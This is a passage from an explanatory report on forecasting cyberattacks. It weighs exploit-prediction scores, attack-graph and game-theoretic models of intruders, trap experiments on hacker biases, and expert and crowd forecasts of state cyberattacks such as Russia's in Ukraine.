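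To make the scores easier to compare, Hellsten and colleagues extended the 30-day probability *p* to a year:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30)

This calculation turns a 1% chance a month into about 11.5% a year by assuming that each month is independent of the others. But attackers tend to return to the same flaws, so the same number of attacks falls on fewer flaws and the true yearly figure is probably lower.

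The study measures how much the systems disagree, so it can't show which one is right. One of them, Lockheed Martin's IronMiner, reportedly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in KEV. But Lockheed Martin trained it to recognise flaws in KEV, and three of the study's six authors work there.

### Who decides whether a flaw has been exploited?

Much of the dispute about EPSS is about which record of exploited flaws to score it against. EPSS and KEV each look poor when judged against the other's data. In December 2022, KEV contained only 5.9% of the flaws that EPSS's partners saw under attack. In the test by Koscinski and colleagues, EPSS gave a score of 0.5 or more to only 19.9% of the flaws in KEV.

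The two records count different things. EPSS's partners count any attempt to use a flaw, even a clumsy one, and can't tell attackers from researchers testing for it. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of the activity, but they can't measure this reliably. The sensors also detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognise.

CISA wants credible evidence of real exploitation and normally lists a flaw only if owners of the affected systems can do something about it. This makes each KEV entry more trustworthy, but the list much smaller. In February 2026 it held 1,513 flaws, compared with 4,599 on a similar list kept by the company VulnCheck (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, 2026). EPSS's partners see attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws a month.

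KEV's dates record when CISA listed a flaw, not when hackers first used it, so they cause the same problem as late dates in incident databases. If an EPSS score rises after the first attacks but before the listing, a test based on KEV counts the rise as a warning. CISA staff also add entries by hand, almost always on working days.

EPSS's own data would settle some of these questions, but most of it is private. Outsiders can download every past score but can't check the attack records behind them. A member of the EPSS group, writing on the website of CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, called the process opaque even to members and warned that the data donations could stop at any time. The same university developed SSVC, a rival system. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* acknowledges that EPSS lacks the real-time attack data in the company's paid model, a comparison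 that also promotes that model.

In May 2025 researchers at CISA and NIST, the American standards agency, proposed a way to estimate which flaws attackers have probably used already. They called it Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, or LEV. It takes a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period, and works out the chance that at least one of the forecast attacks took place:

LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × ... × (1 − *p*ₙ)

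A flaw that scored 5% in each of 12 periods gets a LEV of about 46%. CISA could use such figures to look for flaws missing from KEV. But LEV applies the formula that Hellsten and colleagues used to past scores, and it has the same weakness of treating each month as independent. It also can't be used to validate EPSS, because it is calculated from EPSS scores. If the sensors never detect attacks on a certain kind of device, both EPSS and LEV will be too low for flaws in that device.

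### What people say about a flaw

Forum posts suit this forecast better than the CAUSE forecasts of attacks on a particular company, because forum members do name the flaw, often by its CVE number.

Sabottke and colleagues found in 2015 that discussions on Twitter could reveal real exploits earlier than the usual sources of warnings. In 2018 several of the CAUSE researchers used language models to predict exploitation from discussions on hidden parts of the web. The third version of EPSS included tweet counts among its inputs.

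Forecasters can lose such signals when platforms restrict access to their data. Akhoundali and colleagues report that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for software in February 2023 and that Reddit restricted access that July. They think EPSS no longer uses tweet counts. To replace those counts, they measure attention to exploit code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting the people who bookmark or copy it. Version 5 of EPSS includes a modified form of this measure.

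Hackers can inflate measures of attention by posting tweets or bookmarking code themselves. Jacobs and colleagues recognised that someone could manipulate EPSS this way, but they knew of no case and thought that using many sources would limit the damage. As with the tweets in CAUSE, people may also be discussing a flaw because attacks on it have already begun.

### How much of this is forecasting?

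The figures from Jacobs and colleagues suggest that EPSS mostly identifies flaws that attackers already use. The sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws over 78 months, an average of about 157 newly attacked flaws a month. In December 2022, about 7,800 flaws were under attack. If the number of newly attacked flaws that month was typical, about 98% of the 7,800 had been attacked before.

A program that only repeated the previous month's list might therefore score very well. Jacobs and colleagues compared EPSS with CVSS, KEV, Metasploit and other simple rules, but not with this one, so their results don't show how much of the 82% coverage comes from foresight. Repeating the list should work because, under the work-averse attacker model, hackers keep using their old tools.

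Calder couldn't apply the simple rule itself, because it has no access to the partners' attack records. EPSS is useful to its technicians even when it only reflects attacks the sensors have already detected, as long as the technicians haven't yet fixed the flaw.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's contest comes closer to testing foresight, because it left out flaws already in KEV. EPSS still did eight times as well as chance on the 2025 flaws, but some of the 16 flaws it correctly picked may have been under attack before CISA listed them. CVE-2025-68613, for example, had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after its publication in December 2025 and 0.638 after 30 days, and it entered KEV 52 days after that. We can't tell from the published scores whether the jump came from new exploit code, which would make it a forecast, or from signs of attacks that had already started.

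FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises people to rely on EPSS when they have no evidence that attackers are using a flaw, and to let any such evidence override the score. For Calder, that means repairing every flaw in its systems that is listed in KEV, whatever the EPSS score, and using EPSS to rank the rest. For a flaw published this week, the technicians would do better to check whether it can be reached from the internet and whether anyone has published an exploit.

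## Can an intruder's next move be predicted?

Suppose Calder's technicians didn't repair a flaw in time, and an intruder now controls the dispatcher's laptop. His next move is in some ways easier to forecast than anything discussed so far. The attack is already under way, so the low base rate of attacks no longer matters, provided the alarm that revealed him is genuine. His options are also limited, because the laptop can reach only some of Calder's other computers. But the defenders see only the actions that set off an alarm, which he is trying to avoid.

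### Mapping the routes through a network

An attack graph maps the routes an intruder could take. Each point is a state, such as "the intruder controls the laptop", and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. Formally, the graph consists of a set of states *S*, a relation *r* listing which states a single action connects, a set of starting states *S*₀ and a set of success states *S*ₛ, in which the intruder has achieved his goal. Husák and colleagues trace the idea to 1998. Experts once drew the graphs by hand, but software now often builds them from past alarms or from information about the network.

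To make a forecast, defenders mark the intruder's present state and trace every path from there to a success state. This rules some moves out. If the laptop can't reach the payroll server directly, payroll can't be his next move. To rank the moves that remain, defenders need a probability for each arrow. Here are some invented ones for Calder, covering up to three moves:

| Intruder now has | Next: file server | Next: administrator's password | Next: backups | Next: payroll | Leaves |
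|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 60% | 30% | – | – | 10% |
| File server | – | 60% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Administrator's password | – | – | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The best guesses for the intruder's three steps are the file server, then the password, then the backups. Each guess has a 60% or 70% chance of being right, but the chance that all three are right is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%.

The forecast is more likely to be right if it doesn't have to name the route. The intruder can also steal the password directly from the laptop and then reach the backups, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Together, the two routes give him a 46% chance of reaching the backups. He has a 25% chance of reaching payroll and a 29% chance of reaching neither.

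The intruder gets the administrator's password in 66% of cases, whatever his target, so an alarm on that account would catch him about two-thirds of the time even if nobody could predict what he was after. If the technicians instead made the password impossible to steal, the table would no longer apply, because its figures come from intruders who could steal it.

### When the next step depends only on the present one

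The table is a Markov chain, the kind of model Hoheisel and colleagues used for forum posts. It gives an intruder who found the password on the file server the same 70% chance of going for the backups as one who stole it from the laptop. That may be wrong, because the first intruder may already have seen which files are valuable.

A variable-order Markov model uses more of an intruder's previous actions to predict the next one when there are enough past cases to learn from. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from observed attacks, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American organisation MITRE. Using more previous actions requires far more data, because 20 kinds of action can form 400 possible pairs and 8,000 possible sequences of three. Few organisations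 have recorded that many intrusions.

Defenders also can't see the intruder's state directly, so a hidden Markov model estimates it from the alarms. Suppose that after the intruder's first move there is a 60% chance that he is on the file server and a 30% chance that he has the password. Then an alarm goes off that sounds 80% of the time when an intruder has the password and 20% of the time when he is on the file server. The password is now twice as likely as the file server, because 0.3 × 0.8 is double 0.6 × 0.2, and the chance that he goes for the backups next rises from 21% to 47%.

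A Bayesian network can calculate the chance that an attack succeeds when success depends on a combination of conditions. In an example that Husák and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an attacker can take over a server through either of two flaws. The network starts with a 70% chance that an attacker is present, along with the chances that he uses each flaw and that each combination of flaws is enough to take over the server. Together, these give a 61% chance that the server falls, which rises to 87% once staff know that an attacker is there.

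Other methods adapt algorithms from online shopping and web search. According to *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, Kuwano and colleagues treat groups of attackers as customers and techniques as products, then predict which technique a group is most likely to use next. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) adapts a method for ranking web pages to infer an intruder's target from a few sightings, taking into account the effort each route takes and the value of each computer.

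### How well the methods did in tests

Husák and colleagues found many methods with accuracies above 90% on recorded datasets, but accuracy fell to around 60–70% on live data.

DARPA 2000, the most popular dataset for these models, contains two attack scenarios, and researchers often used only one. Ramaki and colleagues, for example, reported 92.3% accuracy after the first step of an attack and 99.2% after the fifth. But a program that had memorised the staged attack could do as well. The dataset's makers designed it to test detection and did not record the attackers' intentions, so researchers can check a forecast of the next move but not of the final goal.

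The live figure has limited relevance here because only one of the four studies that Husák and colleagues cite for it, by Cao and colleagues, followed intrusions as they unfolded. That study reached 75% on several years of real incident reports. The others used honeypot traffic or outside signals such as tweets to forecast whether attacks would come, or how many. The studies also defined accuracy differently. Researchers have to decide whether a prediction counts as correct when the intruder attacks the server beside the one predicted. Husák and colleagues concluded that nobody yet used attack prediction in practice.

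A later test, Băbălău's *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024), came closer to what Calder's night shift would need. It used three sets of real alerts. The model learns from past sequences of alerts which action tends to come next, and it updates its attack graph as new alerts arrive. On average, the intruder's next action was among the model's top three predictions 67% of the time. This was a 57% improvement over three simpler methods, so if that is a relative gain, they averaged about 43%. Analysts' responses suggested that the forecasts helped them prioritise incidents.

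Newer work has not clearly improved on this, because most of it tests something else. *KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) reports F1 scores between 97% and 99.8% for predicting techniques at each of seven phases of an attack. But its data come from the ATT&CK catalogue, which lists what attackers can do, not what a particular intruder did next. The paper leaves tests on real attacks to future work. *PARD-SSM* (2026) forecasts the next stage with a table of probabilities much like Calder's, but its data are laboratory recordings from 2015 and 2017.

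*AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 408 reports by security companies on past intrusions as the basis for questions about the order of events, such as which technique an attacker probably used at a certain point. Three human experts answered samples of the questions. They got 71% right for techniques and 51% for tactics, the broader aims that techniques serve, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. On yes-or-no questions about more detailed actions, they got 64% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

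This suggests that earlier steps carry information about later ones, but it isn't a forecasting test, because the attacks were already over and a question could mention what happened afterwards. An AI model wrote the questions, so some of the experts' apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. AI models designed for lengthy reasoning did no better on the questions than ordinary language models, and mostly did worse.

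*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a perfect forecast would help. A model ranked alerts by how likely they were to be genuine, then ranked them again using data on what actually happened next. On one dataset, adding 40 minutes of later activity improved the average position of genuine alerts from 22nd to between 8th and 9th. A real forecast of those 40 minutes could not be expected to help more than that. Analysts could get the same benefit by waiting 40 minutes, but the intruder would have that time too. The gain varied with the length of the extra period, and a longer period was not always better.

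### The intruder as a rational player

All these models learn from what past intruders did. Game theorists instead ask what a sensible intruder would do when a defender is trying to stop him. They list the players, the actions open to each and the payoffs from every combination of actions. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

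Suppose Calder's night shift can watch either the backups or the payroll server, but not both. The backups are worth 10 to the intruder if nobody is watching them, payroll is worth 5, and a target under watch is worth nothing. Calder loses whatever the intruder gains. If the night shift always watched the backups, the intruder would take the payroll data, so the night shift has to vary its choice. In equilibrium it watches the backups on two thirds of nights, which makes both targets worth about 3.3 to the intruder on average. The intruder goes for payroll two thirds of the time and the backups one third.

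A rational intruder usually attacks the less valuable target, because the more valuable one is better protected. Calder could know the intruder's motives exactly and still guess right only two times in three, because the intruder randomises his choice to stay unpredictable. More data about the intruder wouldn't help.

In 2012, Lisý and colleagues built a more elaborate game in which the intruder also tries to mislead the defender about his goal. Husák and colleagues list its accuracy against simulated attacks as 38.6%, which would be good if the intruder had twenty moves to choose from but poor if he had two. The defender in this game knows every possible attack and what each target is worth to the intruder, but Calder would not. Equilibria of large games are also often too hard to compute.

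### The intruder who takes shortcuts

People rarely calculate like this. Models of bounded rationality assume that an intruder prefers better options but makes mistakes. One common formula gives the probability that he chooses option *a*:

P(*a*) = e^(λ*U*(*a*)) ÷ Σ e^(λ*U*(*b*))

*U* is the expected payoff, the sum runs over all his options, and λ measures how consistently he picks the best one. If the night shift watched the backups on only half of nights, the backups would be worth 5 to him on average and payroll 2.5. A perfectly rational intruder would always choose the backups. With λ at 0.4 he would choose them 73% of the time, and with λ at zero he would choose each target half the time. Researchers estimate λ from choices people have made.

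Memory models also account for an intruder's experience. In a simple version, he values an option by averaging the results he remembers, with each memory weighted by one over the square root of its age. Suppose he has twice used a password he found in a file. Nine days ago it gained him something worth 10, and yesterday it led him to a decoy worth nothing. Yesterday's memory has three times the weight, so he expects 2.5 from the next such password, although the plain average is 5. A month later the two memories would weigh nearly the same, and he would expect about 4.7. Calder can't run this calculation on a real intruder, because it doesn't know what happened to him on other companies' networks.

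### Setting traps for biased decisions

IARPA, which had earlier run CAUSE, set up the ReSCIND programme (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses) to exploit such mental habits. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its projects, in which researchers hid traps in a practice network, each meant to provoke a particular bias.

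One trap was a set of accounts whose names and group membership falsely suggested administrator rights. It targeted base-rate neglect, the tendency to trust a striking clue and ignore how often such clues mislead. Another was a notes file that offered a quick but risky login and a slower, more reliable way in. It targeted loss aversion, on the theory that intruders would see the slower way as lost time.

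Sixty-one people completed the experiments, which ran from July 2024 to March 2025, after a screening and a test of hacking skill. Each spent two eight-hour days trying to break into the network of a simulated small business and steal valuable data. The network had 38 virtual computers, 13 of them on the only complete route to the deepest targets. The 19 people in the first round and the 22 in the last faced traps, while the 20 who took part in between attacked the same network without traps.

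Beltz and colleagues report that people in the control group got further, but the p-value was 0.0495, barely under the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result could easily fail to replicate. Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages.

The clearest effect was on where people spent their effort. Without traps, 67.8% of commands concerned computers on the true route, compared with 49.5% in the last round. One sentence in the paper states this the wrong way round. Judging by the published spread of results, the true gap is probably between 6 and 31 percentage points. The researchers had to infer which computer each command concerned, and assumed it was the last one the participant had named.

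People who faced traps also set off more alerts on one important computer (p = 0.038), but one of the four traps linked to that computer coincided with fewer alerts. The fake administrator accounts made no clear difference to how people used administrator accounts or how soon they tried to gain higher privileges.

These results show that planted files and accounts can waste an intruder's time, but they are weak evidence that psychological bias is the reason. The control group saw no traps, so the experiment can't show whether a trap designed around loss aversion works differently from any other plausible decoy. Trying a password from a notes file may also be sensible, because it takes seconds and often works. The researchers concede a similar point about accounts with "admin" in their names, which often have special rights.

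The traps could still make an intruder's next move easier to predict, because the defender sets up the choice. Of the 17 people recorded as encountering the notes-file trap, 12 (71%) interacted with it. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%.

The project also tried to infer biases from behaviour. Software turned alerts into a list of the intruder's actions, and a model used that list to raise or lower its estimates of five biases. Repeating an action that had just worked, or dropping one that had just failed, counted as a sign of base-rate neglect, although it is often good sense. A preference for cautious actions counted as a sign of loss aversion. In the notes-file trap, however, the sign of loss aversion was taking the risky login. A single intruder could therefore appear loss-averse by one measure and not by the other.

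### Does personality show in the choice of tactics?

If biases differ between people, a questionnaire might predict how someone will attack. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, tested this on 33 of the 42 people who completed the second and third GAMBiT rounds. Before the task, each person took a test of reflective thinking, a scale of willingness to take risks, and two measures of resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded. The 11 categories the researchers predicted, which they call "techniques", are ATT&CK's broader tactics, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement (moving from one computer to another).

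People who scored one standard deviation higher on reflective thinking used lateral movement about 2.3 times as much (95% range 1.4 to 3.6, based on the published standard error). Risk-takers used more actions for getting into systems and collecting data.

The uncertainty is larger than the paper suggests. Its model assumes that counts vary as independent random events would, but the actual variance was 3.64 times as large. Kim and colleagues say this makes their tests more cautious, but it makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.9. With a rough correction, the range for lateral movement becomes 0.9 to 5.6, which includes 1, the value for no effect. None of the 12 effects the paper lists as significant would remain significant. Reflective thinking would still be linked to the overall mix of tactics, but willingness to take risks would not.

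The paper also concludes that psychology may matter more than expertise, because expertise didn't predict the choice of tactics. But its model tested only whether experts did more or less in total, not whether they chose different tactics.

The researchers also did not forecast anybody's next move, because they fitted the model to the same people it describes. Reconnaissance made up 71% of all recorded actions, so a forecaster who always guessed it would have been right that often. A useful personality model would have to beat that rate with new participants, and it would need a way to measure the personality of an intruder who will not fill in a questionnaire.

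### Do hired hackers stand in for criminals?

The participants were cybersecurity professionals who do many of the same things as criminals, with similar tools. Both must find passwords, discover which computers connect to which, and cope with commands that fail, so findings about these technical constraints probably apply fairly well to criminals.

It is less safe to apply the findings about risk and loss to real criminals. Participants in the experiment could not go to prison or earn a ransom. Being noticed had no consequences for them outside the exercise, whereas a criminal may lose weeks of work. A criminal can also give up on Calder and attack another company, or hand the laptop to a more skilled colleague. The participants had two days and one target, which could make them stick with a failing plan longer than a criminal would.

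They also knew the network was artificial. Some may have suspected that some files were planted, which would make the traps look less effective than they are. Others may have assumed that anything they found was there to help them, as in a puzzle, which would make the traps look more effective.

The selection of participants also matters. For the last two rounds, 238 people expressed interest, 73 passed the skills test and 42 finished. People willing to spend two days on an exercise may be more patient than most intruders. Researchers can't use the hacker types in the criminological literature to correct for this, because nobody has shown that those types predict behaviour inside a network.

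Researchers could test the traps on real intruders by randomly assigning some honeypots to contain them and others to contain ordinary decoys. This would show whether the psychological design adds anything. Most of the intruders would be unsophisticated, though, since honeypots seldom attract skilled ones. A positive result also might not apply to AI systems, which may not share human intruders' biases.

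### Ranking the options

The NATO group concluded that almost no research names an attacker's next action outright, which sounds more pessimistic than the accuracy figures above. Most of the difference arises because Husák and colleagues count choosing the most likely of several known moves as prediction, and the NATO group did not.

In their search of earlier research, McCallam and colleagues found few systems that gave forecasts people could act on. One of these tracked attacks through several stages and combined a model of the intruder's methods with a model of the network. They also thought attack graphs could narrow the set of possible moves, and suggested ranking those moves to decide which flaws to repair first and where to send analysts.

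The group was unsure how much one event in an attack helps predict the next. Radar operators can project an aircraft's path because it can't jump to the other side of the world, but an attack can appear in two distant places at once. The group also compared attacks to lottery draws, in which past numbers don't help predict future ones.

The comparison with a lottery seems too pessimistic when the intruder is already inside one company. He can't move from the laptop to a server it can't reach, and the attack graph records that limit. But the graph contains only what the defenders know. If he knows of a flaw that nobody else does, he can take a route that isn't on the graph, and a model that ranks only the graph's routes will give that move a probability of zero.

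McCallam and colleagues also warned that attackers could feed false information to a forecasting system. An intruder who knew that Calder used one might set off alarms near the payroll server and then attack the backups. The night shift should therefore use the system's ranking to decide where to look first, but keep some watch on the backups even when the system ranks another target higher.

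## How well do experts and crowds foresee major cyberattacks?

The models described so far need either records of many past attacks or a known set of moves for the intruder. Neither exists for an attack that stops freight across a whole country, so a transport minister worried about one has to rely on the judgement of experts or of crowds of amateur forecasters.

### What experts expected of Russia

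When Russia massed armoured forces on Ukraine's border in the autumn of 2021, several experts published forecasts. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) describes two schools of thought, one of which held that hacking might replace an invasion. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that a destructive attack on military systems or civilian infrastructure could pressure Kyiv into concessions.

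Others expected hacking to accompany an invasion. Jason Healey of Columbia University predicted that Russia would begin any invasion with cyberattacks, and two analysts at RAND, an American research institute, warned of massive cyber operations that might make Ukraine's defences collapse. Healey also thought it would be the first time a capable state had risked everything on such attacks, according to *Putin’s invasion of Ukraine didn’t rely on cyberwarfare. Here’s why* (Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues, 2022).

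In January 2022 hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, and Microsoft found destructive software on government computers before it could do serious harm. On 24 February, the day of the invasion, an attack disabled much of a satellite network run by Viasat that the Ukrainian military relied on. It also took thousands of German wind turbines offline. In late March an attack cut the connectivity of Ukrtelecom, the national internet provider, to 13% of its pre-war level, but service soon resumed. Four months into the war, Kostyuk and Gartzke wrote that by general agreement no major cyber operation had disrupted essential services.

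Healey was therefore right about the timing, but the forecasts of a crippling attack were wrong. Giles's forecast is hard to score because he wrote about what an attack could achieve, which no outcome can disprove. None of the experts gave a probability in the passages Kostyuk and Gartzke quote.

Observers also disagreed about how much hacking had taken place in the war in Ukraine. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) quotes one description of the conflict as the world's first full-scale cyberwar and another of Russia's attacks as having "fallen flat". After a month of fighting, many scholars thought Russia had done little hacking, a view that Black's *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* disputes. An article in the magazine Al Majalla also disputes it, arguing that people who saw isolated incidents missed a persistent campaign in support of the army. CSIS's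 *The Hidden War in Ukraine* puts the pace at two to three incidents a week since the eve of the invasion.

These views are compatible if one side is counting attacks and the other is measuring their effects. Russia launched many attacks, as forecast, but they did not have the predicted decisive effect on the war's opening weeks. Kostyuk and Gartzke acknowledge that more attacks may yet come to light, but Russia could hardly have hidden a week-long national blackout.

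### Why the attacks achieved so little

Kostyuk and Gartzke had already studied military and cyber campaigns between rival states from 2000 to 2010, and found that states mostly used the two independently. A hacker needs time to find a usable flaw and must find another once he has used it, whereas artillery can keep firing as long as it has shells. Hacking also can't occupy territory. In Ukraine, Russian troops used the local phone and internet networks, and Russian spies could listen in on calls and traffic there.

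Other explanations are specific to this war. According to Chatham House, Google's analysts concluded that Russia expected a short war and used up access to Ukrainian networks that it had spent months acquiring. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine* argues that Russia used its full range of cyber capabilities and failed, and suggests that Russia may not have expected Ukraine to restore services so quickly with outside help.

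Kostyuk and Gartzke doubt that Ukraine's defences were the main reason, because the attacks they could observe looked hasty and did only temporary damage. But good defences would also keep damage temporary. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) thinks several causes probably combined, including Russia's limitations, the efforts of Ukraine and its partners, and the nature of cyberspace.

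These explanations imply different forecasts for the next war. If strong defences protected Ukraine, a badly defended country should expect worse. If Russia planned poorly, an attacker who prepares for a long war might do far more damage. If hacking is rarely combined with fighting, neither weaker defences nor better planning would matter much.

When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, hackers sponsored by the Russian government took down Georgian government websites and gained control of important internet servers. That precedent gave reason to expect heavy hacking in 2022, but the broader data from 2000 to 2010 pointed to little. The data gave the better forecast this time, although Kostyuk and Gartzke say their analysis describes an overall pattern and isn't meant to explain individual cases.

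### How long volunteers stay interested

The war also attracted volunteers. Some commentators expected hacktivists to play a large part, and security companies predicted that their attacks on Russia would escalate throughout 2022.

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, checked this using data from January to June 2022. The data covered about 275,000 verified defacements, in which a hacker replaces a web page with their own message, and 1.7 million flooding attacks, which send a website so much traffic that it stops responding. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025), in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, did the same for the war between Israel and Hamas.

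| | Attacks on Russia after the invasion of 24 February 2022 | Attacks on Israel after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First defacements | A large wave about 7 hours later | Within a few hours |
| Peak of the surge | 209 defacements, on the first day | Nearly 140 defacements, 12 days later |
| Decline | Back to normal after about two weeks | About five defacers still active after three weeks |
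| Flooding attacks | Rose sharply after 6 days and stayed high for about a month | A small rise with no clear link to the war |

Only 2% of defacements in the 2022 data hit Russia or Ukraine. Most messages left on those sites didn't mention the war, and 46% were for amusement or reputation. One of the two defacers the researchers interviewed said, "I join fast and leave fast." Both had run short of targets and lost interest.

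The IT Army of Ukraine, a government-backed volunteer group, posted lists of Russian targets to more than 200,000 Telegram subscribers. Defacers hit only 1.5% of the 3,845 listed targets, and never on the day the group listed them. The group had more influence on flooding attacks, since 31% of the internet addresses it listed were among the victims at some point.

The security companies' prediction was therefore wrong for these two kinds of attack, at least up to June. The data don't cover leaks of stolen documents, which often made headlines, or attacks by states. They also miss defacements that nobody reported and flooding attacks sent directly to the victim.

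The timing of the surge was similar in the two wars, but its size was much harder to foresee. One person carried out 178 of the 209 defacements on the day of the invasion. In May another hacker broke into one server that hosted 760 websites and claimed 764 defacements in a day, which Vu and colleagues treated as an outlier. Flooding attacks on Israel ran at a fifteenth to a twentieth of the level in the Ukraine war.

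### How much warning politics gives

Volunteer hackers' attacks are strongly linked to political events, but they come with little warning. Defacers had shown almost no interest in Israel before 7 October. On HackForums, posts about the conflict rose from near zero to around 270 a day only after the war had started, and Vu and colleagues found no members discussing how to attack either side. The flooding attacks on Russia were easier to prepare for, because they began almost a week after the invasion.

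Suppose Calder Freight's country went to war. Defacers usually scan a country's web addresses for common flaws, and in the Israeli case 76% of the defacements hit business addresses ending in .co.il. Calder's old booking website would therefore be a plausible victim, even though it has nothing to do with the war. The technicians should update it the same day and expect the higher risk to last a few weeks. This fits the finding by Fesenko and colleagues that news helps most in predicting protest and sabotage.

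The timing of attacks by states is harder to predict, because preparation may have started months before the political event. These attacks can also mislead people who read them as political signals. Some informed observers took the January 2022 attacks on Ukraine as evidence that Moscow was more serious about hacking than about invading, but it invaded within weeks.

Long-running hostility between countries is even less help in predicting when an attack will come. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Relations between Russia and Poland had been bad for years, so the grid's operators couldn't have used them to predict an attack that month.

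### The White Hat tournament

Forecasting tournaments avoid one weakness of the Ukraine forecasts by requiring people to state probabilities. The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament ran from March 2022 to June 2023 on Metaculus, a website where the public can forecast events and receive scores. The R Street Institute and Red Branch Consulting sponsored it, and Metaculus' *White Hat Cyber* (2022) lists prizes of $2,500.

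*Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports that 37 of the tournament's 43 questions had a clear answer. (Beck works for Metaculus.) Of those 37, 31 were yes/no questions, and 30 of these resolved "no".

The tournament used a logarithmic score, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = 1 + log₂(*p*)

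A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and a forecast of 100% for the right answer scores 1. Confident mistakes score far below 0. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance scores 0.93 if it doesn't happen and −3.32 if it does.

The crowd's median forecast on cybersecurity questions scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.29 for all yes/no questions on Metaculus. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with better records, scored 0.64, compared with 0.33. These higher scores suggest that the crowd was good at forecasting cybersecurity, but the questions may have been easier.

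Consider a forecaster who gave every question a 5% chance of "yes". He would score 0.93 on each of the 30 questions that resolved "no" and −3.32 on the other, an average of (30 × 0.926 − 3.32) ÷ 31 = 0.79. Other fixed answers would also have done well:

| Chance of "yes" given to every question | Average score on the 31 questions |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.79 |
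| 1% | 0.77 |

Even someone who said 30% every time would have slightly beaten the crowd's median. This comparison relies on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that only one answer in 31 would be "yes". It is also slightly inexact, because the published averages include a 32nd question, which asked for a number. The answer fell outside the permitted range, so Metaculus scored it like a yes/no question. If someone who always said 5% had lost 3.32 points on that question too, their average would have been 0.66, about the same as the weighted forecast.

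The questions covered much more than hacking, including whether Congress would authorise at least $50 billion for the semiconductor industry. The only yes/no question to resolve "yes" was whether the US would claim that a Russian disinformation campaign had tried to influence the 2022 midterm elections. Every yes/no question about an attack therefore resolved "no", including one about the men's football World Cup and one about satellite navigation. The crowd mostly avoided false alarms, but we can't tell from the tournament whether it would have recognised a real attack coming.

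Brooks and colleagues recommend asking more questions about quantities and trends. The crowd did worse on the five questions of that kind than Metaculus forecasters usually do, scoring 0.70 against 1.44, but five is too few to judge. Brooks and colleagues also suggest recruiting industry experts as a comparison group. This tournament had no such group, so it couldn't show whether the crowd knew anything that specialists didn't.

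### Later forecasts, including attacks that use AI

Most questions about major attacks that have resolved since then have also resolved "no". Two examples from Metaculus are *Will critical US infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks before 2023?*, where 440 forecasters ended at 1%, and *Will a cyberattack directly cause one or more deaths in 2022?*, where 59 forecasters ended at 16%.

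Final figures like these overstate how well crowds foresaw the outcome, because an event that has not yet happened becomes less likely to happen in time as its deadline approaches. Metaculus gives the crowd's forecasts on the Russian question a score of 59.6 on a version of the same scale where 100 is perfect. A constant forecast of about 24% would have earned the same score. For the question about deaths, the equivalent constant forecast is about 36%.

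Three more questions, two of them about AI, also resolved "no". Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025, and the crowd's forecast was 0.5%. The forecast for Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025) ended at 11%. The forecast for RAND's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which ran from December 2025 to July 2026 with 67 forecasters, ended at 4%.

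If all five final forecasts gave the correct probabilities, there was about a 71% chance that none of the events would happen. If the true probabilities were twice as high as forecast, that chance was still about 47%. Five "no" outcomes are therefore very weak evidence of whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

The RAND question also shows how much a forecast depends on the question's wording. A two-hour outage could be enough, but the attack had to make substantial use of AI, a credible source had to attribute it to a state, and it had to disrupt infrastructure in one of 19 named countries. Attacks by criminals didn't count. Poland wasn't on the list, so the answer would have been the same even if the attack on the Polish grid had succeeded. RAND has since closed the forecasting programme.

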